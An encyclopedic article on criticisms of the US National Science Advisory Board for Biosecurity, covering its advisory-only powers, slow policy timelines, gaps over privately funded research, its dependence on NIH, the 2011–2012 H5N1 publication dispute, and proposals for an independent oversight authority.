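# Criticisms of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity as a model of advisory oversight

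## What the board is and what it was set up to do

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts and government officials that advises the United States government on biological research that someone could misuse or that could start a pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created it in 2004, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that pays for most federal medical research, runs it. The board cannot approve, stop or fund an experiment, but its reports contributed to each of the main US policies on such research between 2012 and 2024. People who criticize those policies for opposite reasons have therefore criticized the board too.

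### Dual use research and the Fink report

In early 2001, Australian scientists published an experiment on the mousepox virus. They were looking for a contraceptive to control rodent populations, and they inserted a gene for an immune signal called interleukin-4 into the virus. The altered virus killed many of the mice, including some that were immunized and some that were genetically resistant to the disease. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) recounts the resulting worry that the same technique might make other pox viruses, including smallpox, deadlier. Research like this, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone who intends harm, is called "dual use".

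After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens, but those laws did not control knowledge. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US national academies, convened a committee on that gap under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. The committee judged that existing rules might well protect laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms. It also found that no national or international body had the authority or responsibility to assess a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before the work began.

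The committee named seven kinds of experiment that called for such a review:

- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- making a pathogen spread more easily
- changing the range of hosts it can infect
- helping it escape diagnosis or detection
- turning a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

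Review would start with the institutional biosafety committee, the local panel that already oversaw genetic engineering at institutions that received NIH funding for it. Hard cases would go to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and possibly to the NIH director, for approval or refusal. Journals would regulate publication themselves.

Fink's committee recommended the board separately, as a forum where scientists and security officials could keep talking, review the list of worrying experiments from time to time, and advise on a particular manuscript if asked. The committee gave it no power of refusal, so the board has been advisory since the original plan, although that plan also included a stage at which someone could say no.

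HHS chartered the board in March 2004 and changed "Biodefense" in its proposed name to "Biosecurity". At the launch, Miller reported in *New US board for biosecurity* that the approach would rely on voluntary guidelines, with no penalties for ignoring them. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a briefing for Congress, lists the charter's twelve duties. Most concerned general matters, such as criteria for identifying dual use research, a code of conduct, training, and national policy on publication. But the board was also expected to give guidance on specific experiments that were novel or unusually complex, and to advise institutions whose biosafety committee had rejected a proposal. It first met on 30 June 2005.

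### The terms

Nearly all life science is dual use if the term covers any conceivable misuse. In 2007 the board therefore defined a smaller class, *dual use research of concern*. As Rappert quotes the definition, this is research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, animals or the environment. The definition depends on "reasonably" and "directly", and applying either word requires judgment. The board expected few projects to qualify.

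*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Much of it is routine, such as altering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is over the small part that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, which officials have renamed several times. The 2017 rules used the term *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen* for a pathogen that a laboratory has enhanced and that could set off a pandemic. The 2024 policy used a closely related term, *pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential*.

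*Biosecurity* is protection against theft and deliberate misuse, and *biosafety* is protection against accidents. The Fink committee's subject was biosecurity. The board's present legal mandate covers both, as does the argument over gain-of-function research, since a virus that escapes by accident can spread just as well as one released on purpose.

A *funding agency* is a federal body that pays for research. The main ones in this field are NIH and its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

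### The legal design

For its first years, the board's legal basis was mainly the health secretary's charter. In 2006 Congress gave it some tasks concerning training and capacity in the highest-containment laboratories, to be done only when the secretary asked. In December 2022 Congress required the secretary, acting through the NIH director, to have such a board. That law is now 42 U.S.C. 283r.

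Under the statute, the board provides "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" to federal departments on the safety and security oversight of biomedical research. The law gives the example of reviewing policies for dual use work that the government conducts or supports. The current charter, reproduced on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, follows the statute closely and adds any related issue that the secretary may direct. It no longer lists individual experiments separately, as the 2004 list of duties did, but the secretary could still refer them to the board under the general power to refer issues. Neither the statute nor the charter lets the board issue orders, inspect laboratories or withhold money, and NIH says the board takes up issues "at the request of the United States Government".

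The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and picks the chair. Members come from fields including virology, law enforcement, plant health and scientific publishing. They serve terms of up to four years and may stay on until a successor arrives. Under the National Institutes of Health's *NSABB Charter 2016* (2016), the secretary consulted the heads of agencies that conduct or support life science, and every member held a security clearance of Secret or higher. The 2024 charter contains neither provision.

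The board also has non-voting *ex officio* members, who belong to it because of their government posts. The statute requires at least one from each of eight bodies: HHS, the Departments of Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security, Energy and State, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Ex officio* members do not count toward a quorum, which is a majority of the voting members in office.

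NIH supplies the board's staff, and an NIH employee calls the meetings and approves the agendas. The 2024 charter puts the yearly cost at $147,127, plus $43,539 for a fifth of one staff member's time.

### From a request to a rule

The board's most recent completed report began with a government request to evaluate the 2017 review framework, known as P3CO, under which HHS reviewed proposals to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding them. Officials asked whether the framework covered the right research, including whether it should extend to unmodified pathogens; how to handle such work abroad; and how to balance security against openness with the public. The White House science office and the National Security Council separately asked the board to review the older policies on dual use research of concern.

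A request of this kind goes first to a working group. Shea noted that in the early years these groups met in closed session and brought their drafts to the full board. Under the current charter, a working group normally cannot report directly to a federal official, so the full board must deliberate on its advice. The board votes in public unless the secretary closes the meeting. In this case, the full board met on 27 January 2023, and its report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*, came out that March.

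The board's role ended with its report, and the White House science office was free to accept, alter or drop any of the recommendations. The office invited comments on the report from scientists, biosafety professionals and others. It also had to satisfy a new national biodefense strategy and a 2022 act of Congress. On 6 May 2024 it issued its own policy, to take effect a year later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that policies of this type do not have the force of law. Funding agencies enforce them through the terms of grants, and an institution that breaks those terms risks losing its funding or being refused more. Privately funded research is mostly outside the system. The exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which is backed by legal penalties and registers laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens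 and toxins, whoever funds the work.

Gerald Parker, a veteran of federal biodefense posts, counted twelve reports from the board since 2006 when he testified to the Senate in July 2024. Three of them, according to Parker (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, shaped policy:

- The 2007 report, on a framework for overseeing dual use research, informed the policies of 2012 and 2014, which had funding agencies and research institutions review seven kinds of experiment on fifteen listed agents and toxins.
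- The 2016 report, on evaluating gain-of-function proposals, informed the 2017 review framework.
- The 2023 report informed the 2024 policy, which joined the rules for dual use research of concern with those for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

Advice on a single paper has followed a much shorter process. In 2005, *Science* was about to publish a reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus by federal scientists and their colleagues when the health secretary asked the board for its view. According to Shea, the members agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risk of misuse and recommended an accompanying editorial on biosecurity, which the journal ran. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, complained of an "11th-hour intervention" from the secretary's office and said he would have published the paper even against the board's advice, unless the government had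 classified it.

### The board in 2026

Xavier Becerra, then health secretary, signed the board's current charter, which took effect when it was filed on 7 April 2024. It runs for two years, until April 2026, unless the department renews it. In September 2026 the National Institutes of Health page still carried that charter, and there is no public sign of a new one.

The board's charter may not have been renewed, but the evidence is not conclusive. The National Institutes of Health's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) announced in March 2018 that the board's charter would be renewed on 7 April of that year. In March 2026, the agency's *Office of the Director, Notice of Charter Renewal* (2026) did the same for a cancer research committee. There seems to be no such recent notice for the board. But since 2018 the board has become a committee that Congress requires, and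 the rule behind the earlier notice may not apply to it. HHS could also have renewed the charter without updating the web page.

If the board's charter lapsed, the board would not be abolished in law, because the statute would still require the secretary to have a board. That requirement would go unmet, however, because every committee of this type needs a charter before it formally exists, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains.

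The board's membership and meeting record also suggest that it is dormant, whatever the state of its charter. The September page listed five voting members out of a possible 25, chaired by Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University, and no new appointments have come to light. With five members, three make a quorum. The *ex officio* roster listed eleven officials, including Jeffery Taubenberger, acting director of NIAID, who helped to sequence the 1918 influenza virus. The last listed meeting took place on 21 November 2024.

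The board formally still has an assignment. The government asked it how to limit the risks from computer models, including AI tools for biological design, and from datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The request refers throughout to the 2024 policy, which a new policy replaced on 20 July 2026.

Other advisory bodies have closed altogether. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026) reports that HHS closed 75 of 273 advisory committees in 2025, 49 of them at NIH. One of the 75 was the successor to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, where Fink's committee had wanted to send the hard cases.

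Some critics say the board had no power, worked slowly, depended on the agencies that fund the research, and could not oversee privately funded work. Others say the board and the rules it inspired discouraged legitimate science.

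## The charge that the board was weak, slow and blind to private research

Critics who want tighter control of pathogen research mostly attack the whole oversight system, and fault the board as the part that could only give advice. In a June 2022 comment published by NIH (2022), Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, complained that the agencies overseeing dual use research also fund it, that almost none of it gets a federal review, and that the government's list of fifteen agents included no coronavirus. The rules also did not cover institutions without federal money, and lacked the force of law. Other critics add that the board and the government took years to correct faults that outsiders had pointed out.

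### Authority

The board's influence depended on what agencies did with its advice. Parker, a former chair of the board, told the Senate that after its 2016 advice, White House guidance in January 2017 asked departments that fund such research to set up their own reviews, and only HHS did. HHS's funding agencies were supposed to refer risky proposals to a department-level committee, and between 2017 and 2019 they referred three. Parker thinks this may be partly because the guidance came without an order to implement it, detailed instructions for scientists and agencies, published criteria for identifying the projects, or money.

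The number of projects referred for review has hardly grown. NIH had referred four to HHS by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. HHS accepted three only after some of their experiments were changed or removed, and the fourth was not funded. So the department's review did change projects the few times it took place.

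It is hard to say how many projects should have gone to the committee. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which Parker co-wrote, cites a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals. Of 368 respondents at federally funded institutions, 53 reported that their workplace did research that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Snyder and colleagues accept that this figure is probably too high, because some respondents shared an employer and some may have misunderstood the definition. But it would have to be far too high to be consistent with four referrals in seven years.

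Part of the shortfall may have an innocent explanation. NIAID has its own committee that looks at proposals first. GAO says that researchers whose work seems to need the department's review can go ahead with that review, change or remove the experiment in question, or submit a new proposal. Some experiments may therefore have been changed or dropped before they were counted. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wrote in an April 2022 letter published by NIH (2022) that he had heard from one investigator who claimed more reviews than the official national total. He asked whether there was more than one level of review.

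Critics have also named projects that they think the committee should have seen. Lipsitch and four others, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, wrote to the board in January 2023. Their letter, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document “Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science”* (2023), pointed to experiments on mpox and on a recombinant form of the COVID-19 virus. Some experts thought that both met the definition, but neither went through the 2017 framework. Ebright cites coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that the US government funded and NIH judged to be outside the policy. He adds that this research may have caused the pandemic, which remains unproven, but the complaint about the missing review does not depend on that claim.

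The board made none of those decisions. NIH decided what to refer, other departments chose not to adopt the guidance, and the White House and HHS failed to supply the criteria and the money. The board's share of the failure lies in its definitions. In 2016 it reserved extra federal oversight for research that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and the 2017 framework used the same test. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022), a *Science* article that Lipsitch and Relman co-wrote, objects that COVID-19 overwhelmed health systems even though it kills fewer than 1% of the people infected. A laboratory could have made a comparable virus without meeting the test for extra oversight.

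The board corrected this in its 2022 and 2023 drafts, and the January 2023 letter praised the correction. But the letter also criticized the new draft for not specifying who would decide, and at what stage, which proposals needed the department's review. A late addition limited the policy to research likely to pose a "severe threat", which in practice would leave the first judgment to a program manager at the funding agency. Parker thought the 2024 policy still had a version of this problem, because it was unclear whether anyone would catch a project that the scientist had not flagged.

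### Speed

The time between the board's advice and the resulting policy has varied a great deal.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Report on dual use research to the federal policy | 2007 to 2012 | about 5 years |
| The same report to the policy for institutions | 2007 to September 2014 | about 7 years |
| Report on gain-of-function research to the White House guidance | May 2016 to January 2017 | under 8 months |
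| The same report to the HHS framework | May 2016 to December 2017 | 19 months |
| Request to review the policies to the board's report | January 2020 to March 2023 | 38 months |
| That report to the new policy | March 2023 to May 2024 | 14 months |

The longest delays came after 2007, when the board had already finished its work. The government did not issue the first policy until March 2012, during a public dispute over two bird flu papers. Of the delays in the table, only the 38 months after January 2020 were spent waiting for the board.

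The usual defense of those 38 months is the pandemic. On 22 January 2020, *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for published reviews and high-level approval of each experiment. The board discussed reforms in public the next day, but did not hold another listed meeting until 28 February 2022. *Risky ‘gain-of-function’ studies need stricter guidance, say US researchers* (Kozlov, 2022) attributed the delay to COVID-19, and Lipsitch agreed in April 2022 that the pandemic had "understandably diverted attention". The board reported 13 months after it resumed, a reasonable pace for a part-time committee, although the pandemic had also made its subject more urgent.

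Under its charter, the board should meet about three times a year, as needed. The National Institutes of Health page lists 28 meetings between June 2005 and November 2024, or about one and a half a year. The longest gap lasted 32 months, from May 2017 to January 2020. Others lasted 23 months from 2012, 25 months from 2020 and 22 months from 2023. COVID-19 cannot explain the gaps that began in 2012 and 2017.

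The list understates the board's activity because it omits working group sessions and some closed meetings, such as the one in March 2012 on the bird flu papers. The board also helped plan a government workshop on dual use policy in September 2017. But the 32-month gap covered the period when HHS adopted its framework and its agencies referred only three projects, when a review would have been most useful. An NIH employee calls the meetings, so the members could not call one themselves. The board therefore depends on the agency it advises for the chance to notice that its advice is not working, which is a real weakness of the model.

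The delay over the board's current assignment, on computer models and AI tools in biology, is harder to defend. The request came some time after the 2024 policy and covers:

- tests of whether an AI model can help with dangerous tasks in biology
- safeguards on models already in use, including checks on who the customers are
- the choice between releasing a model openly and giving only controlled access
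- ways to share research results and datasets responsibly

The NIH page lists no report on the subject, and only one meeting since the policy appeared.

The board was warned early about computational methods for designing pandemic pathogens. In June 2022, Lipsitch, Relman and 32 others recommended oversight of these methods and mentioned AI by name. That September, a smaller group told the board in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document “Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations”* (2022) that its draft did not address them. The group repeated the complaint about the next draft in January 2023. So the board was slow to take up the question, and since November 2024 the government seems to have given it no opportunity to answer.

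The process can move faster, as it did in 2016. The government began its review of gain-of-function research in October 2014, the board reported 19 months later, and the White House issued guidance before the next president took office. Funding for some of the experiments was on hold throughout, which gave scientists and agencies a reason to want a decision. There was less pressure in January 2023, when the board approved its next report. Lawrence Tabak, then running NIH, said only that a policy would take "longer than one month" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023), and it took more than fifteen.

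The executive branch has been no quicker without the board. A May 2025 order gave the White House science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It took about fourteen months from the order, the same as the wait after the board's 2023 report.

### Privately funded research

Most of the rules are enforced through the terms of federal grants, so a company or foundation laboratory that takes no federal money loses nothing by ignoring them. Snyder and colleagues give the example of a reckless, privately funded scientist who tries to make the MERS coronavirus spread more easily. No federal authority could prevent the experiment, even though MERS has killed about 35% of known patients.

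Critics differ on how much research the older rules covered. Pannu and colleagues write that neither the dual use policies nor the 2017 framework applied to research without federal funding. Parker is more precise, noting that the 2014 dual use policy did cover privately funded projects at institutions that also received federal money. Under the 2024 policy, these institutions had only to attest that they applied the same internal controls to those projects, which weakened federal oversight in this respect.

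Fairly little research escapes federal oversight altogether. Snyder and colleagues cite an estimate that the private sector does 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States, and that about a quarter of this, or 6% of the total, has no federal oversight. They expect little of it to involve pandemic pathogens, which have few commercial uses. Even so, one accident with such a pathogen could start a pandemic.

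The government also may not know what private laboratories are doing. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, was following up a complaint about parked cars when she found an illegal facility with nearly a thousand mice and samples of twenty infectious agents. Federal inspectors concluded from the labels that there were no select agents, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided it had no authority to help with testing or cleaning up. Because the business seems mainly to have packaged fraudulent test kits, the case is better evidence of how little the government knows about private laboratories than of dangerous research in them.

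The board did consider private research. In 2016 it recommended oversight of all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever paid for it, but the government's 2017 rules covered only federally funded research. In its January 2023 draft, the board drew attention to the gap again, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a group that investigates public health agencies. However, in their letter, Lipsitch, Relman and their colleagues listed the extension of oversight to private research among the matters the draft still did not address. The fair criticism is that the board did not press its 2016 recommendation hard enough.

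Pressing harder might not have changed much, since Parker says extending oversight to private research would need new powers from Congress. In December 2022 Congress told the White House science office to establish or update a policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that this law was the first to mention them. It required review only of federally funded proposals.

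GAO recommends, more modestly, that a single federal body evaluate high-containment laboratories across the country and assess their combined risk, including the risk from privately funded research on pathogens with pandemic potential. The body would inform the government about the laboratories and their risks, but GAO does not propose that it approve or refuse experiments. The recommendation was still open in December 2025.

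### The proposed remedies

Pannu and colleagues want to repair the existing system. They want every federal agency that funds such research to submit it to independent review, with experts from outside government and published decisions, and they want new policies or laws to cover private work. They also want journals to require proof that research on pandemic pathogens has gone through the government's review. This would put some pressure on private scientists even without a new law, but not on companies that don't want to publish.

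Ebright wants a single federal agency that neither conducts nor funds research, with binding rules for every institution. His model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's control of fissionable materials. Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefense program at George Mason University, proposed a similar agency to a Senate committee in 2024. It would also resemble the nuclear regulator, and according to George Mason University's *Preventing a Pandemic*, it would close the loophole for private funding.

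Snyder, Parker and their colleagues gave the most detailed version of the idea in January 2025. Their independent authority would report to the president and regulate all research in the United States, regardless of who funds it. A panel inside the authority would review every project involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Research institutions would still review other dual use research of concern and send their results to the authority, which could overrule them only in extreme cases. The authority would also register laboratories, take over the select agent program and offer advice on how to comply. The board would continue as one of its advisory committees.

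An authority like this would need an act of Congress, and some of the life scientists Snyder and colleagues consulted feared it would slow research. The authority need not cost much. Parker notes that the whole select agent program cost $26.5 million in 2016, when NIAID had $4.7 billion for research.

Congress has instead been considering Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Unlike the NSABB, this board could veto federal funding for high-risk research. In the version that a Senate committee approved by 8 votes to 1 in September 2024, the board would have an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Applicants for federal money would have to state whether their research was high-risk, and funding agencies would check the answers and send the high-risk proposals to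 the board. The board would have no power over research that needs no federal money.

*A Risky Review of Research* (Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz, 2024) gives the fullest criticism of that 2024 text. An agency would have to notify the new board 30 days before making an award, and the board could then take 120 days to decide, so a high-risk project could wait up to 150 days longer than before. Agencies would also have to certify that the remaining proposals were not high-risk, which could delay those too. The board could review any life science proposal, whatever its risk, and could widen its own definition of dual use research of concern. Its conflict-of-interest rules might exclude the scientists who know the work best.

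The seriousness of the delay would depend on how many proposals went to the board. Four projects in seven years would not burden it. But the bill also covers dual use research of concern, and NIH officials told GAO that they support 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the fifteen agents in the older policies. Not all of those would count as high-risk, but even a fraction would be a heavy load for nine people. Koblentz and colleagues also warn that scientists might turn to private or foreign funders to avoid the board, in which case the Act would widen the gap it leaves open.

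Members of both chambers reintroduced bills for such a board in March 2025, and the criticisms of the 2024 text may not all apply to the later bills. There is no public sign that the Act had become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

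## The charge that the board was too close to the agencies that fund research

NIH pays for much of the research that the board advises on, and it runs the board. Critics make three accusations, often without distinguishing them: that funding agencies voted on advice about their own research, that they chose the board's questions and information, and that voting members depended on the agencies for grants. The first accusation is wrong. There is good evidence that NIH controlled the questions and much of the information, but very little that grants affected anyone's vote.

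### What NIH controls

Officials from the funding agencies sit on the board only as *ex officio* members, who have no vote under the charters of 2008, 2012 and 2024. They can join the discussion, however, and on the latest roster they outnumber the voting members. NIAID's acting director is among them, but the law requires only a representative of HHS. The department already had officials on the board from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and its own preparedness office, so it could leave NIAID off.

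The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has much more control over procedure. Under the current charter, posted on the NIH website, an NIH employee calls the meetings, approves the agendas, and sets up the working groups that draft reports. This employee also attends every meeting, can adjourn one in the public interest, and chairs it if told to. Members who wanted to examine how NIH had handled one of its own grants would need NIH's approval to put the matter on the agenda.

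NIH also supplies all the board's staff, and their number has fallen sharply. The 2008 version of HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* allowed for the equivalent of 2.9 full-time staff. The 2012 charter allowed for four, at a cost of $388,334 a year, and the 2024 charter allows for 0.2. With so little help, part-time members can hardly check what an agency tells them.

### The bird flu papers

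The main test of the arrangement came in 2011, with two papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. NIAID had funded both. An NIH panel had made such research a priority in 2006, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, and one panel member recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

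Ehrlich (2014), a retired Arizona judge who served on the board, explains in *H5N1* that the White House national security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with HHS, which asked the board for advice. Eight members received copies on 12 October 2011, and the rest of the board soon joined them. They exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but withhold the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would see. It had never recommended such a restriction before. The board announced its advice on 20 December, and HHS accepted it. In a joint comment in both journals, more than 20 members explained that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication", as Grant reported in *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*.

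This first recommendation is the best evidence that NIH did not control the members' judgment. An agency that has paid for research normally wants it published, but the members advised against full publication of work that NIH had treated as a priority.

### The reversal

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by academic flu researchers, who favored publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data there, clarified how dangerous their viruses were, and then revised their papers. NIH asked the board to reconsider the papers at a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March.

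The members had a good deal of new material. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) lists the revised manuscripts, unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. The members also questioned both scientists. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told them that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up a system for sharing the methods with selected people. They also heard that such a system could endanger an international agreement on sharing flu samples. In practice, this left a choice between publishing in full and not at all.

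The members voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, once he had made some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that withholding the findings would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term, while most of its benefits would take longer to arrive. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced on 19 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the board.

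David Relman, then a board member, voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous and had not had enough time to assess some results that had not yet been peer reviewed. He felt the process was unbalanced and wanted people to ask questions about "the manner and process" of the reassessment.

### Osterholm's letter and NIH's answer

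Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota and another dissenter, made the complaint in detail. On 12 April 2012 he wrote to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from a news service that Osterholm's own research center publishes, describes his main objections:

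- The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them.
- Nobody from front-line bird flu control was there to test the claim that publication would help surveillance.
- The security briefing ignored the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

Osterholm thought that officials cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing the risks and benefits carefully, though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

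In a reply of 25 April, Patterson denied that NIH had wanted any outcome except a rigorous discussion, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Patterson wrote that NIH had sent the members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm, that an Agriculture Department official and a senior World Health Organization official had spoken for surveillance and control work, and that many members had found the security briefing "thorough and helpful". Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite, according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions from him.

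NIH drafted the agenda and arranged the speakers for a decision about research it had funded, which would be a poor arrangement even if everyone acted in good faith. A hidden plan to fix the result seems unlikely, since NIH showed the members the agenda eight days ahead.

It is harder to say whether this changed the result. The new information satisfied even Osterholm, the meeting's harshest critic, about Kawaoka's paper, which he voted to publish. The result on Fouchier's paper would have been different if four members had voted the other way. The loss of the middle option may have mattered most, because Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access to some of the data.

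NIH did not invent the obstacles to controlled access, however. The Dutch government had invoked European export-control law before the meeting, and the board itself acknowledged difficult legal questions in its findings. Nobody can tell how much the new evidence, the international pressure and the narrower choice each influenced the twelve votes, because all three came within a few weeks and the board deliberated in private. If the members had had their own staff, they could at least have got a second opinion on what Collins told them.

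### Dependence on grants

The evidence on grants is thinner. Many of the board's scientists received NIH money, and some observers wondered whether they would risk offending their funder. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan and a member since the board began, told *Nature*, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind". He said he had followed his conscience in favoring publication of both papers. Anthony Fauci, then director of NIAID and a non-voting board member, called the idea that the institute would take revenge on members "preposterous".

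So at least one member was aware of the pressure, but there is no evidence that it changed a vote. NIH funding also doesn't stop every scientist from criticizing the agency. Richard Ebright, one of its harshest critics, was leading three NIH-funded projects when he testified in August 2022, according to the U.S. Senate's *Revisiting Gain of Function Research* (2023). But Ebright was not on the board, and a less outspoken grantee might behave differently.

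The charter provides for members with a conflict of interest to recuse themselves. Recusal can deal with a member's stake in a particular paper, but not with a general reliance on NIH. If the board excluded everyone who relied on NIH grants, it would lose many of the people who understand the research best.

The outlook that board members share with the funding agencies may matter more than fear of losing a grant. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) argue in *Antipodal Biosecurity?* that scientists, like most interest groups, prefer to regulate themselves, and that review panels need political and social scientists as well as biologists. The oversight proposed in the board's 2007 report relied heavily on researchers to monitor their own projects. But the Fink committee, which NIH did not run, had also wanted review to begin locally, so the board's preference for self-monitoring is weak evidence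 of NIH's influence.

### The new charter and the change of members

Critics also suspect that NIH weakened the board because of the bird flu review. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) accuses the agency of quietly removing the review of specific experiments from the board's charter in April 2012. The 2008 charter lists that duty, but the charter that the health secretary approved on 4 April 2012, five days after the March meeting, omits it. The new charter also said that the board would give advice "as requested".

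The change was smaller than it sounds. NSABB's *Dual Use Research and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, an NIH question-and-answer document from the same period, explains that the board could still review an experiment or a paper if the health secretary asked. The bird flu papers had come from HHS, so they could have reached the board under the new charter. The charter was also due for renewal that week, so the timing does not prove much. But research institutions could no longer bring a rejected proposal to the board themselves, so the board depended more on the government for its work.

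After November 2012 the board did not meet for almost two years. Osterholm told Reuters in August 2014 that NIH had scheduled three telephone meetings for members who wanted to discuss how to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, then canceled all three at the last minute. NIH said the board had not met because there was no need for it. Relman said the government had ignored the board and "in essence, silenced" it.

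On 13 July 2014, NIH emailed 11 of the board's 23 voting members to say that it had replacements for them. This was two days after officials released the findings of an investigation into the mishandling of anthrax at a federal laboratory. NIH suggested in the email that the news might be "welcome", according to Begley and Morgan of Reuters. One of the departing members told the reporters that the 11 included nearly everyone with experience of the bird flu debate.

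NIH called the change a routine rotation. The eleven were the last of the original members, and NIH had extended their four-year terms several times, according to CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*. Relman had "some suspicion" that members' opinions had played a part, but no objective evidence. Keim, who also lost his seat, rejected the idea. The mix of departing members supports Keim's view, because it included Imperiale, who had favored publishing both papers, as well as Relman and Osterholm, who had opposed publishing Fouchier's.

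Ebright told Reuters there could be "no serious doubt" that NIH wanted to end the review of gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens. But in October 2014 the government asked the board for advice on that subject, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. NIH's explanation accounts for who left, but not for the long break in meetings or the loss of so much experience at once. Keim said that a few members should have left each year, and that NIH had let a backlog build up.

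### Independence from the funder

Ehrlich, who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, concluded in 2014 that a presidential commission should replace the board. The commission would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. Its members could see security information and consult experts from outside government. Officials from interested agencies would still attend, but an agency that had funded a piece of research could take only a limited part in discussing it, because Ehrlich thought such an agency had a stake in promoting the results. In March 2012, NIAID's director had taken part in the debate on the papers.

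The commission would deal with most of Osterholm's complaints about the agenda and the choice of speakers. It would do less about grants, because federal agencies would nominate some members and many of the scientists would still need research money. Ehrlich also left open whether the commission's advice should bind the funding agency. A later president could abolish the commission by executive order, the same way it would be created.

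Ebright also objects to the funding agency's power to decide which projects the advisory board or anyone else reviews. He told the Senate in 2022 that the government had paused 18 gain-of-function projects from 2014 but let at least seven resume almost immediately, and that NIH had failed to identify others that the pause should have covered. He therefore wants a separate oversight agency. In a statement published by the campaign group Biosafety Now in 2024, he endorsed the Risky Research Review Act, which his Rutgers colleague Bryce Nickels praised for replacing "decades of self-regulation". A conflict of interest could explain why NIH identified so few projects, but so could the narrow definitions and missing criteria in the rules.

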